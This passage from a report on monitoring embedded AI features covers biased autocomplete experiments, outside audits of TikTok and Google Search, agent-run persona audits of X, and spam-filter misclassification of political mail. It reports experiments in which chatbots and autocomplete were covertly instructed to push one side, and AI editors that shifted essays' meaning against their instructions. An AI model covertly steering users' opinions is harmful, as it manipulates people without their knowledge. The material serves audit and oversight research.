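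A pilot study that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform suggests that the subject matters more than whether the persuasion is hidden. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero. The pilot was not preregistered.

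The results therefore don't conflict. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured how far biased suggestions move people who are already writing about the issue, while Velez and colleagues measured how far a biased chatbot moves people in something close to ordinary use. Nobody has tested autocomplete under conditions like those in the chatbot study. The effect could be larger than the chatbot's, because autocomplete appears when the writer has already taken up the subject and doesn't have to steer the conversation toward it. But people may seldom write about contested policies, which would reduce the effect. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the chatbot platform concerned the 2026 US midterm elections, even though the elections were weeks away.

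Users who accept an autocomplete suggestion also put its argument into a statement of their own, which they don't have to do when they read a chatbot's argument. That might make the effect stronger or longer lasting, but none of these experiments tested this directly.

### From a planted bias to a real product

These experiments don't show that any autocomplete now on sale favours a political side, because the researchers added the bias themselves. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues first placed a single hidden instruction before the participant's text, but when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model followed the writer. They had to add a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side. An ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction, so its tendency to follow the writer should weaken any constant slant.

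The suggestions in the 2026 experiments were also much longer than the few words Smart Compose typically offers. A 24-word suggestion has room for a claim and a reason, while a shorter one may only finish a sentence whose point the writer has already chosen. Follow-up was short, so the half-point shift may fade, as the effect of the social media pilot did. The three autocomplete papers support one another, but they share several authors, so a replication by an unconnected team would add more than another paper from the same group.

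There is better evidence that language models can pull writing in one direction without anyone intending it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a study of 118 people in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions led the Indian participants toward Western styles of writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had language models revise essays that people had written in 2021. Even when asked only for grammar edits, the models changed the meaning and tended to shift the essays in a common direction. Human revisions of the same essays were smaller and more varied.

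These findings concern style and meaning rather than political attitudes, and Abdulhai and colleagues studied revision rather than autocomplete. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, describes a more relevant study of AI tools that tidy up people's social media posts. The edits consistently favoured one side of an argument, even when the tools were told to leave the meaning unchanged. An accidental slant in autocomplete is therefore plausible, but its frequency and strength are unknown.

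### A lean that only counting can reveal

One suggestion in the death penalty essays was that the punishment should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many Americans hold that view, and an employee who checked the suggestion for offensive or false content would have no reason to remove it. The problem would be how rarely the feature suggested the opposing argument, and the employee could not learn that from even ten examples.

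The usual signals would not reveal the problem either. Users are unlikely to complain about suggestions that most of them consider balanced. A high acceptance rate would not be reassuring, since people readily accept what they don't disagree with. A log of only the accepted suggestions would be incomplete, because people who accept nothing may also be influenced. To detect bias, a provider has to keep a sample of all the suggestions displayed, label which side each one favours, and count the labels.

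Suppose that the suggestions on some issue should favour each side half the time, but in fact favour one side 55% of the time. A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the number of labelled suggestions needed to detect this:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so one in twenty tests of an even feature would wrongly show a lean in one direction or the other. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect four out of five features with a 55% lean. The 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. Reviewers would label 783 suggestions and investigate if 419 or more favoured the same side. With only 100 labelled suggestions, their chance of detecting a 55% lean would be less than one in five.

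The required number rises steeply as the lean shrinks. A 60% lean takes about 194 labels, and a 52% lean about 4,900.

Labelling mistakes also increase the sample size needed. If reviewers assign one suggestion in ten to the wrong side, a true 55% lean looks like 54%, and the sample has to grow to about 1,220. That error rate is plausible, since the raters in the 2023 experiment agreed on only 84.1% of the sentences that more than one of them labelled. The formula also assumes that the suggestions are independent. Suggestions from the same essay are not, because they all respond to the same writer, so it is safer to take one per document.

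Labelling 783 suggestions would take a few days at most, but finding them may be harder. If one displayed suggestion in 200 concerns the issue, reviewers would have to search about 157,000 to find 783. In private mail, reviewers may not be allowed to read any of them.

It is also doubtful whether such a small lean matters. The model in the experiments was set to favour one side throughout, whereas a feature with a 55–45 split has a net lean a tenth as large. If the effect shrinks in proportion, which nobody has tested, the half-point shift becomes about 0.05 points, which is similar to the effect of the covert chatbot and negligible for one person. But a lean pushes millions of users the same way, so its effects don't cancel out as those of random errors largely do. Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election.

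Even a clear result would need interpreting, because an even split is not always the right standard. If 55% of the people writing about fracking oppose it, an autocomplete that matches its users' views will oppose it in 55% of its suggestions. On a question of fact, an even split could be a fault. A provider can measure the feature's lean separately from its users' by giving it a fixed set of neutral openings and counting how many completions take each side. This doesn't require reading anyone's mail. Outsiders can run the same test on any feature they can type into, as researchers have done with search suggestions.

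## Outside tests of search suggestions, rankings and AI summaries

In an outside audit, people test a system by looking only at its outputs, without seeing its code or records. A simple way to do this is to type fixed openings into a feature and count what it returns. Researchers and campaigners have used outside audits to examine search suggestions, comment rankings and the AI summaries above search results. They found faults in products already in use, in one case after the provider said it had dealt with the problem.

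### Test accounts and repeated queries

Many features need a more elaborate test because their output depends on the user. Google says its autocomplete predictions depend partly on the user's language, location and past searches. Two people who type the same words can see different suggestions, so an auditor who uses one ordinary account sees only the suggestions for that account.

Auditors create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and give each one a profile, such as an age, a location or a search history. All the accounts make the same requests, ideally several times, while a person or program records the output each one gets. The auditors then check whether the output differs more between accounts with different profiles than between accounts with the same profile. Even identical accounts rarely get exactly the same output, so without this comparison auditors could mistake ordinary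 variation for special treatment.

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) used this method to test whether TikTok orders the comments under a video differently for people with different politics. The researchers set up 25 accounts in April 2025. Ten searched for left-leaning channels and watched their videos, ten did the same with right-leaning channels, and five did neither, as controls. To check that TikTok was responding to this activity, the researchers looked at the videos it recommended to each account, and they kept 17 of the 20 partisan accounts. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left.

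The 17 partisan accounts and the control group then opened the same 65 videos about the 2024 US presidential election. All the videos came from politically neutral channels and had plenty of comments from both sides. A script recorded the comments in the order TikTok displayed them.

The accounts saw almost the same comments. Yan and Wu measured this with the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the different comments seen by two accounts that only one of them saw. If two top-ten lists differ by one comment, the accounts saw eleven different comments between them and two of those appeared on only one list, so the distance is 2/11, or about 0.18. The average distance was below 0.08 on every video, so more than half the pairs of accounts saw the same ten comments.

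The order varied more. For each video, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one account's list into another's, and ranked all the pairs of accounts from most to least alike. They then calculated

*R* = (*B* − *W*) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/4)

where *B* is the average rank of pairs from different political groups, *W* is the average rank of pairs from the same group, and *N* is the number of accounts. *R* is about 0 if politics makes no difference, and 1 if every pair from different groups is less alike than every pair from the same group. On most videos it was close to 0, but on more than a quarter it exceeded 0.25.

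Whether the order favours the user's own side is less certain. Only five of the strongly reordered videos had comments mixed enough to test this, and all five came from C-SPAN, a US public-affairs broadcaster. On three, right-leaning comments appeared in certain high positions more often for right-leaning accounts than for left-leaning ones. Left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern.

A user could not have noticed any of this from one screen, and TikTok offers no other comment order for comparison. Yan and Wu know of no earlier audit of the comment ranking, although researchers have often tested TikTok's main feed. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) reports that in one such test, teenage test accounts that engaged with posts about mental health began to receive videos romanticising suicide within three to four hours. The apparent lack of earlier audits of the comment ranking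 is some evidence that outsiders examine minor features less than prominent ones, but it does not show how closely TikTok's own staff monitor them.

### Crisis referrals in Google Search

*Google Search* (2026) compares an embedded feature with a conversational one more directly. It comes from Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families. From 19 May to 1 July 2026, testers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old and recorded 2,624 interactions with two AI features. AI Overview is a summary that appears automatically above the search results. AI Mode is a chatbot-like page within Google Search that people choose to open, where they can ask follow-up questions.

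The tests covered subjects from homework to deepfakes. For each feature, the researchers identified 214 mental health prompts that clearly called for a crisis line or a medical referral, and counted how often the feature provided one.

| Prompts | AI Overview | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% of explicit statements, about 50% of indirect ones | 96% |
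| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |

Common Sense Media sets its minimum at 95%, based partly on how well human crisis lines perform. In the table, only AI Mode's result on suicidal thoughts reaches that minimum.

The overall gap of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus nine points. The true margin is wider because some prompts belonged to sequences of related searches, but it would have to double to cover the gap.

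One reason is that AI Mode carries context from one question to the next, while AI Overview answers each search separately. One tester searched for extreme ways to lose weight and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Overview listed skin conditions. AI Mode linked the mark to the earlier searches, identified it as a possible sign of repeated vomiting, and urged emergency care. But missing context doesn't explain all of AI Overview's failures, because it also missed 29% of the explicit statements about suicide, which were clear without earlier searches.

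AI Overview was also weaker on questions unrelated to crises. When testers asked about events that had not happened, such as a Senate vote "yesterday", AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time and AI Overview about 50%. The gap in referrals may therefore reflect a difference in how well the two systems answer questions in general as much as the care Google took over safety.

Common Sense Media concludes that Google already has a safer technology and has chosen not to extend it to AI Overview. This is plausible, but AI Overview would have to keep and use a child's recent searches to interpret a new one in light of them. Common Sense Media itself asks what AI Mode retains and for what purpose.

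The researchers also found that neither Google's family safety guidance nor its content policies for Search mention AI Overview or AI Mode. Google may have unpublished rules for these features, so the finding only shows a gap in what parents can read. Both features are missing, so it does not suggest that Google neglects the embedded one, AI Overview, in particular.

The test is weak evidence that small features get less care. It compares an embedded feature, AI Overview, with a conversational one, and both received Common Sense Media's lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk". There is also no sign that either is a neglected part of the product. AI Overview appears above the results of most US searches on a service that handles an estimated 14 billion searches a day.

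The test also does not show that a separate assistant would have done better, because Common Sense Media did not include the Gemini app. In earlier tests, it gave the Gemini versions for children, teenagers and schools its second-lowest rating, "High Risk", and gave Gemini the lowest rating for mental health support. Gemini and the AI features in Google Search differ most clearly in their controls. Google applies separate policies to children and teenagers who use Gemini, and parents and schools can switch it off, but they cannot remove the AI features from Google Search without blocking the whole search engine.

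Only missed referrals lower the percentages, so a feature that added a crisis line to every answer would score 100%. Common Sense Media defends this choice by citing research indicating that offering help to someone who doesn't need it does no harm. The institute within Common Sense Media that ran the tests did so entirely from the San Francisco Bay Area. It receives some of its money from technology companies, including makers of products it evaluates. Google says it has since made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified these changes when it published.

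Answers also vary from one attempt to the next. When testers repeated identical questions about history, 43% of the repeats differed materially in accuracy, depth or perspective. A single bad answer proves that a fault can happen, but testers need many attempts to estimate how often it does. This also makes complaints harder to investigate, because a parent who reports a harmful answer may not be able to reproduce it. Unless the family took a screenshot, only Google could have a record of what the child saw.

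### Search suggestions for 13-year-olds

Search suggestions can do harm before a person has typed anything. In April 2025, researchers at the campaign group Global Witness noticed during other work that TikTok was suggesting sexual search terms to accounts registered as belonging to 13-year-olds. They told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, the group repeated the test with four new accounts in late July and early August and found the same problem.

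The group published its results in October 2025. Nicolaci da Costa explains in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* that the group used seven UK accounts, on phones restored to factory settings so that no search history could influence the results. The testers also turned on "restricted mode", which is meant to limit sexually suggestive content. On three of the accounts, sexualised suggestions appeared the first time the tester clicked on the search bar. The testers reached pornography within a few clicks on all seven.

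TikTok replied that it had investigated the claims immediately, removed content that broke its rules and begun improving its search suggestions. It also said it has more than 50 safety features and settings for teenagers and removes nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone views them.

The reply includes a success rate for videos but not for suggestions. Removing videos may not solve the problem, because a suggestion can itself be unsuitable for a 13-year-old, whatever it leads to. A company could have a good record on videos and still not know how often its search bar points children towards pornography.

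Seven accounts are enough to show that the safeguards failed, since an account registered to a 13-year-old should never receive such suggestions, but too few to estimate how many children saw them. The repeat test is more informative because it shows that the problem had persisted or returned months after TikTok said it had acted. The BBC reports that the researchers also came across users discussing the suggestions in TikTok comments, one of whom asked, "what's wrong with this app?" TikTok therefore had signs of the fault on its own service, whether or not its staff were looking for them.

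### Rules for one suggestion and patterns across many

Google publishes rules for its search suggestions. Among other things, they ban suggestions that are sexually explicit or hateful, or that take a position for or against a politician or party. Automated filters try to catch these suggestions, and enforcement teams remove any that the filters miss, along with closely related variations.

Autocomplete has its own published rules, but the family guidance and content policies that Common Sense Media examined do not mention AI Overview. The older and smaller feature has the clearer rules, possibly because Google has had many more years to learn from its embarrassing predictions.

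A rule that judges one prediction at a time can miss a pattern across many. In *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) typed queries about four racial groups into YouTube and recorded the suggestions. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what wording implies about social groups and their standing. The suggestions fell into five contexts: appearance, ability, culture, social equity and manner. Some repeated old prejudices or reflected tension between groups, while others expressed resistance to racism or hopes of getting beyond race.

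Their method identifies which kinds of stereotype occur but not how often. As with the one-sided suggestions about the death penalty, each suggestion may break no rule by itself. If most suggestions about one group concern appearance and most about another concern achievement, the stereotype lies in the difference between the lists.

### What outsiders cannot see

An outside audit shows how a feature responds to the inputs the auditor chose, but not how often people type them. Outsiders cannot use Common Sense Media's 58% to calculate how many children missed out on help, because nobody outside Google knows how many children make searches like the 214 in the test. Outsiders also usually cannot tell whether a referral was missing because the model left it out, a filter blocked the answer, or the system decided not to show a summary. An investigator needs the provider's logs to answer these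 questions.

European law obliges the largest online platforms to give researchers access to public material. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, do this through research interfaces that return posts in response to queries. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much of what a user sees is available through these interfaces. They ran one test account on Instagram in the months before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok around the 2025 German election, and saved everything that each platform sent to the browser. This gave them more than 4,000 posts, which they tried to find through the interfaces.

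They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts, and these came with less information than the user's browser had received. In a 2023 comparison by other researchers, TikTok's interface supplied 17% of the data fields and Instagram's supplied 42%, though the Instagram figure is based on a single post. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record content warnings, fact-checks and limits on a post's distribution. With those fields, an outsider could have seen whether the platform had noticed a problem and acted on it.

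The 50% figure for Instagram overstates the gap today. For much of the study, full access covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts in the test feed. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then, in November 2025, to 100. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only about 2.5% of those posts.

The interfaces also omit live streams, Instagram "stories" that disappear after a day, and posts that the user or the platform has removed. By early March 2025, about 23% of the TikTok posts in the study were no longer available. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts probably broke TikTok's rules, so a researcher who relies on the interface will underestimate how much rule-breaking content users saw. The platforms have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this material, since a person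 who deletes a post may not want it kept in a research database.

Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments a week, while the ten most discussed posts in the study had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each. The study used two accounts that followed election news, so it cannot give a reliable average for either platform, and less data may be missing at quieter times. But the gaps are large enough that researchers who find no faults in the official data cannot conclude that users saw none.

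Even with complete data on posts, researchers could not answer every question about a ranking, because the order differs between users. Yan and Wu used TikTok's interface to find videos with comments from both sides, but they used test accounts to record the order in which the comments appeared.

### Errors in the audit itself

Auditors' mistakes can also produce false findings. For *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) asked four AI assistants to recommend cafés, restaurants and bars in two parts of Bali, and compared 2,208 answers with a list of 4,776 venues there. The same errors could occur in an audit of any feature that recommends or ranks things.

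A program matched the names in the answers to the venues on the list. In a preliminary analysis, the odds of a recommendation were 1.70 times as high for venues in the Foursquare database of places as for other venues. Pitenin then corrected errors in the name matching without changing the answers, and the ratio fell to 0.84. The margin of error ran from 0.63 to 1.13, so the data no longer showed a clear difference.

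The first result arose because the program failed more often to recognise the names of venues that were missing from Foursquare. It therefore missed more recommendations of those venues, which made the Foursquare venues look more successful. A larger sample would not have helped, because the program would have kept making the same mistake.

Another false result came from how Pitenin compiled the list. He had added 70 venues because an assistant named them, and the lookup he used for them did not collect opening hours. These venues raised the recommendation rate among venues without hours, so venues with listed hours seemed to have about half the odds of being recommended. The result passed the usual statistical tests, and Pitenin discounted it only after tracing where the data came from.

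The study's funder, Norly, sells tools that help businesses appear in AI answers, which is a reason for caution. But Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data and reported results that did not suit the company's interests, including the one about Foursquare.

When Pitenin asked the same assistant the same question again, the two sets of venues shared an average of only 22% to 45% of their combined entries, depending on the assistant. Answers two weeks apart differed no more than answers from the same week, so most of the variation was random, not the result of a change in the product. An auditor who asked once before an update and once after it could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the update.

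### Audits run by AI agents

Outside audits take a lot of work. Yan and Wu labelled 4,256 comments by hand to study the political order of 14 videos. Scripted accounts are cheaper than human volunteers, but they tend to behave simply, and researchers usually make accounts with different profiles behave differently. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning account then see different posts, researchers can't easily tell whether the platform responded to the accounts' behaviour or to their profiles.

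In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model operate the accounts instead. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in all, on the social network X from 5 to 28 November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and decided, based on the persona, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

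Within each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile. Another 20 displayed a different age, 20 had a name suggesting a different gender, and 20 appeared to be in a different location. The model's instructions stayed the same for all 80. The effect of a change, such as a different age, is then

effect = *E*[*Y* | new age, same persona] − *E*[*Y* | original age, same persona]

where *Y* is something the researchers measure, such as the share of toxic posts, and *E* is its average. Because the persona is the same on both sides, any bias in how GPT-4o plays it should largely cancel out.

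Averaged over all the personas, age, gender and location had almost no detectable effect on what X's algorithm added to the feed. But of 252 effects measured for individual personas, 26 passed the usual 5% test, about twice as many as chance would produce, and tests on all the personas together ruled out the possibility that the profile made no difference to anyone. The same change had opposite effects on different personas, so the effects cancelled out in the average. The imagined mail service had the same problem, with overall accuracy staying steady while one hospital's letters sank in the ranking.

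The researchers also compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological feed of followed accounts. Toxic posts made up about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed and 3.9% of the chronological one, a relative increase of 39%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, while right-leaning ones saw no clear change. These figures do not isolate the effect of ranking, because the algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow.

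Each version of a persona had only 20 accounts, so the individual effects are too uncertain to rely on, and Morosini and colleagues treat them as exploratory. All the accounts were new, and the test took place just after a presidential election. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it imitates. This matters more for the overall level of toxic content than for comparisons within a persona, because the algorithm responds to what each account likes and follows.

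For embedded features, this method's main advantage is that auditors could repeat it. After every update, a team could run the same personas through a search bar and compare the results for each kind of user as well as the average. Providers could do this before a launch, as Morosini and colleagues suggest, and would have the logs to explain the results. Outsiders would gain a larger sample but still not know how many real users resemble each persona.

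Outside testers also depend on the platform not to remove their accounts. During Common Sense Media's study, Google flagged and removed many of the test accounts. Companies have good reasons to remove fake accounts, and Common Sense Media welcomed Google's ability to detect unsafe activity. The group proposes that platforms approve certain accounts for safety research, which would stop the removals. But the provider would then know which accounts belonged to auditors, and the auditors would need a way to check that those accounts got the same product as everyone else's.

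## What error reports reveal about spam filters

Outside auditors can only guess how often real users encounter a fault. The provider of a spam filter has better evidence because users constantly report its mistakes. Spam filters therefore pose the strongest challenge to the claim that small features go unwatched. They are unglamorous, and EU law treats them as minimal risk, but engineers have spent decades improving them against senders who want to defeat them. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses* that Gmail's filter scanned hundreds of billions of messages a week.

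### From a score to the spam folder

A spam filter combines many signals about a message into a score. In a letter to the US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, Google (2022) said Gmail's signals include the sending server's numerical address, the domain name the mail comes from, whether a bulk sender has authenticated itself, and what users did with earlier messages.

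The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and represents the model's confidence that the message is spam. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter acts on everything above it. TSPA, a professional association for people who enforce the rules of online services, gives the example of a system that removes content scoring above 0.99 and sends anything between 0.8 and 0.99 to a human reviewer. A mail provider can hardly have its staff read private messages, so it puts doubtful ones in the spam folder for the recipient to review.

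When someone moves a message to the spam folder, Gmail generally sends later messages from that sender to the person's spam folder too. These reports also help train the filter for everyone else. They are imperfect training data, though, because people also report mail when they have forgotten that they subscribed, when a sender writes too often, or when they are clearing out a full inbox.

### Errors that nobody sees

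Spam in the inbox annoys recipients, and they can easily report it with a nearby button. Wanted mail in the spam folder goes unreported unless the recipient looks for it. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) says users open that folder "very infrequently". If Gmail blocks a message outright, the recipient can't find it in any folder to report the error.

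Suppose that a filter makes 1,000 errors of each kind in a day, and that users report 30% of the spam they receive but only 5% of the wanted mail they lose. The provider gets 300 reports of missed spam and 50 of lost mail. It could easily conclude that missed spam is six times as common, when the two errors are equally common. To correct the count, it would have to divide each number of reports by its reporting rate:

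300 / 0.30 = 1,000 and 50 / 0.05 = 1,000

The provider cannot work out the 5% from the reports themselves, because it doesn't know how much lost mail nobody found.

A provider that relies on raw reports may also choose the wrong threshold. The figures below are invented and use the same two reporting rates.

| Threshold | Spam delivered | Wanted mail removed | Total errors | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
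| 0.99 | 400 | 20 | 420 | 121 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 32 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 300 | 320 | 21 |

The threshold of 0.50 produces the fewest complaints but more than twice as many errors as 0.90. Most of its errors are lost messages, which may matter more than a stray advertisement. A provider can avoid choosing such a threshold by first setting a limit on how much wanted mail can be lost, which TSPA mentions as one way to choose a threshold.

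Google has published figures for both errors. In 2015, it said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that the false positive rate, the share of wanted mail that the filter removes, was 0.05%, according to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*. The false positive rate is harder to establish because someone has to find the removed messages first. In its 2022 letter, Google wrote that it also aims to deliver the mail people want, and supported this by repeating that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure doesn't measure whether wanted mail is delivered, since a filter that blocked every message would score 100%.

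### A failure noticed in ten minutes

Google monitors whether Gmail's spam filter is running. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes a failure that began at 05:02 Pacific time on Saturday 24 January 2026, when a component that analyses incoming mail had a temporary error. Other systems kept retrying their requests, and the retries overloaded the spam checks for several hours.

Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers at 05:12. They added capacity, switched off some functions and limited retries, and the problem ended at 09:55, after 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail placed a banner on affected messages to warn that it hadn't scanned them. Some mail arrived up to ten minutes late, and some promotional and social messages lacked their usual labels, but Google reported no lost mail. Google first notified the public at 08:34, about three and a half hours after the failure began.

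An alarm went off within ten minutes, before dawn on a Saturday, which suggests that the filter wasn't neglected. But this failure was easy to detect, because any large service counts checks that time out or return errors. Those counts don't change if a filter runs normally but misjudges one group of senders.

### Campaign mail in the 2020 election

The best-documented dispute about misclassified mail concerns messages from US political campaigns. Iqbal and colleagues opened 102 e-mail accounts, 34 each with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of both main presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages from 1 July to 30 November 2020.

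The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican messages and 8.2% of Democratic ones to the spam folder. Outlook sent 75.4% of Republican messages and 95.8% of Democratic ones to spam, a higher share of each party's mail than Gmail. Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic messages than for Republican ones.

Perhaps the two parties simply wrote different kinds of e-mail. To test this, the researchers used propensity score matching, which compares only messages that resemble each other. For each Gmail message they estimated

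*e* = Pr(sender is Republican | features of the message)

where the features included the number of words, capitals, links and images. They then paired each Republican message with a Democratic one that had nearly the same *e*, and discarded messages without a close match. They repeated the exercise using words typical of various campaign topics. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points each time.

Matching can only rule out differences in the features it includes. The researchers could not see how other recipients had treated the same mail, and they suggest the filter may have learned from voters who marked some campaigns as spam. They had "no reason to believe" that any provider had created the gap deliberately.

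In a second experiment they corrected the filters, using four accounts on each service for each kind of correction. Merely reading the messages made little difference. Moving them made a large one at Gmail:

| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic mail marked as spam | Republican mail marked as spam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
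| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Gmail's filter largely corrected itself for someone who kept moving mail out of the spam folder. Few people do that, and Outlook's and Yahoo's filters barely changed when the researchers did it.

### What Google, regulators and courts made of it

Three Republican committees complained to the FEC that the filter amounted to an illegal corporate gift to Democrats. Google replied that the researchers had ignored the sending servers, the domains and whether senders had authenticated themselves. The study did omit domains and authentication, but it examined the servers. Iqbal and colleagues found that more than 80% of each party's mail came through four marketing services, two of which both parties used. They left servers out of the matching because they thought a filter was unlikely to penalise such large companies.

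Google also objected that 34 Gmail addresses were too few to represent 1.5 billion users. This is a weak objection to the main result, because the 22 untouched accounts gave similar results and the gap was very large. A better objection is that all the accounts were new, so the filter had no history from which to learn what their owners wanted.

The FEC dismissed the complaint 6–0 in January 2023 (*MUR #7991*). In *MUR 7991*, Blumberg (2023) explained to the committees that a service counts as a contribution only if its purpose is to influence an election, and that Google had credibly shown that its filter had a commercial purpose. The commission reached this result even assuming the 2022 study was sound. It also remarked that Google had not explained with any specificity why the filter treated the parties' mail differently, and the decision did not settle that question.

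The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. The trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), so the courts did not establish what had happened. The appeal judges reasoned that filtering is a service to Gmail's users, not to senders such as the committee. They added that a duty of care towards senders "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity". That worry is reasonable, since roughly half of all e-mail is spam. But senders are often better placed than recipients to notice missing mail, and the ruling leaves them with little leverage.

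### The fundraising links of 2025

On 28 August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering in Gmail might be an unfair or deceptive practice and could lead to an investigation (Ferguson, 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). He relied mainly on press reports that Gmail was flagging Republican fundraising mail as dangerous while similar Democratic mail got through. The letter did not announce an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and Google denied any political bias.

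Krebs on Security (2025), a computer security news site, offered another explanation. It cited a firm that maintains spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. In the last week of July 2025, mail from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed hit the firm's traps nearly four times as often as mail from ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. The operator of a widely used blocklist reported a similar pattern. This is good evidence that the two platforms' mail reached people in different ways, though it doesn't show how much of the filtered mail the recipients had wanted. Krebs on Security is less reliable on the 2022 study, which it dismisses as debunked work by political consultants, although computer scientists at North Carolina State University wrote it.

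A later estimate suggests that much wanted mail did disappear. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports on a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, which found that first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo between 30 June and 15 September 2025. The period began when a Republican consulting firm alerted Google to the problem and ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that, in Barrabi's account, had been flagging the mail improperly.

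Both explanations can be true. Careless mailing can put a sender on a blocklist, which then also stops mail to people who asked for it. Because the fall occurred at three competing companies, a shared cause is more likely than a political decision inside Google.

The amount of money lost is less certain than the fall in donations. Ellis and Powell estimated that 142,126 missing donations, including some from an earlier episode that affected only Outlook, would have been worth $117 million. That is about $820 each, which seems high for a first gift online, so the total may include later gifts from the same donors.

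For monitoring, the dates matter more than the total. Google's own systems detected the overload of January 2026 in ten minutes. In 2025 an outside firm with a financial interest in the mail reported the problem, and 77 days passed before Google dropped the blocklist.

### A new programme with a one-sided measure

In August 2026 Google announced a programme for political senders, which began on 8 September. Google still weighs a sender's reputation and its recipients' reactions before deciding where a message goes, according to *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from NGP VAN, which supplies software to campaigns. Headlines nevertheless described the programme as a way past the filter, among them The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). An earlier pilot, from September 2022 to January 2023, did exempt approved campaigns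 from the usual filtering at first.

Political campaigns in Google's new programme must pass identity checks and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, explains that Google measures this rate over 14 days from the messages users mark as spam. Suped, an e-mail software company, says in its guide *How does Google calculate spam rate* that Google can divide those reports by the mail that reached active users' inboxes, leaving out mail in the spam folder.

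If a campaign sends 100,000 messages, 80,000 go to spam folders, and recipients report 50 of the other 20,000, its spam rate is 50/20,000, or 0.25%, and it meets the condition. The rate would be the same whether or not the people whose messages went to spam wanted them. The programme therefore gives Google a strict measure of how much unwanted mail reaches inboxes, but no comparable measure of how much wanted mail is filtered out.

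### Why an accurate filter gets worse

A spam filter becomes less accurate over time even if nobody changes it, because the mail changes. Engineers call this drift. TSPA notes that models for detecting spam will "necessarily degrade" as spam evolves, and need regular retraining. Legitimate mail changes too. If a hospital starts sending its appointment letters through a new mailing company, for example, the filter may no longer recognise them.

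Imagine a filter that wrongly removes 0.05% of wanted mail at launch, or 500 messages in a million. A year later, 2% of wanted mail comes from senders unlike any in its training data, and the filter removes 5% of that mail. It now loses

(980,000 × 0.0005) + (20,000 × 0.05) = 490 + 1,000 = 1,490

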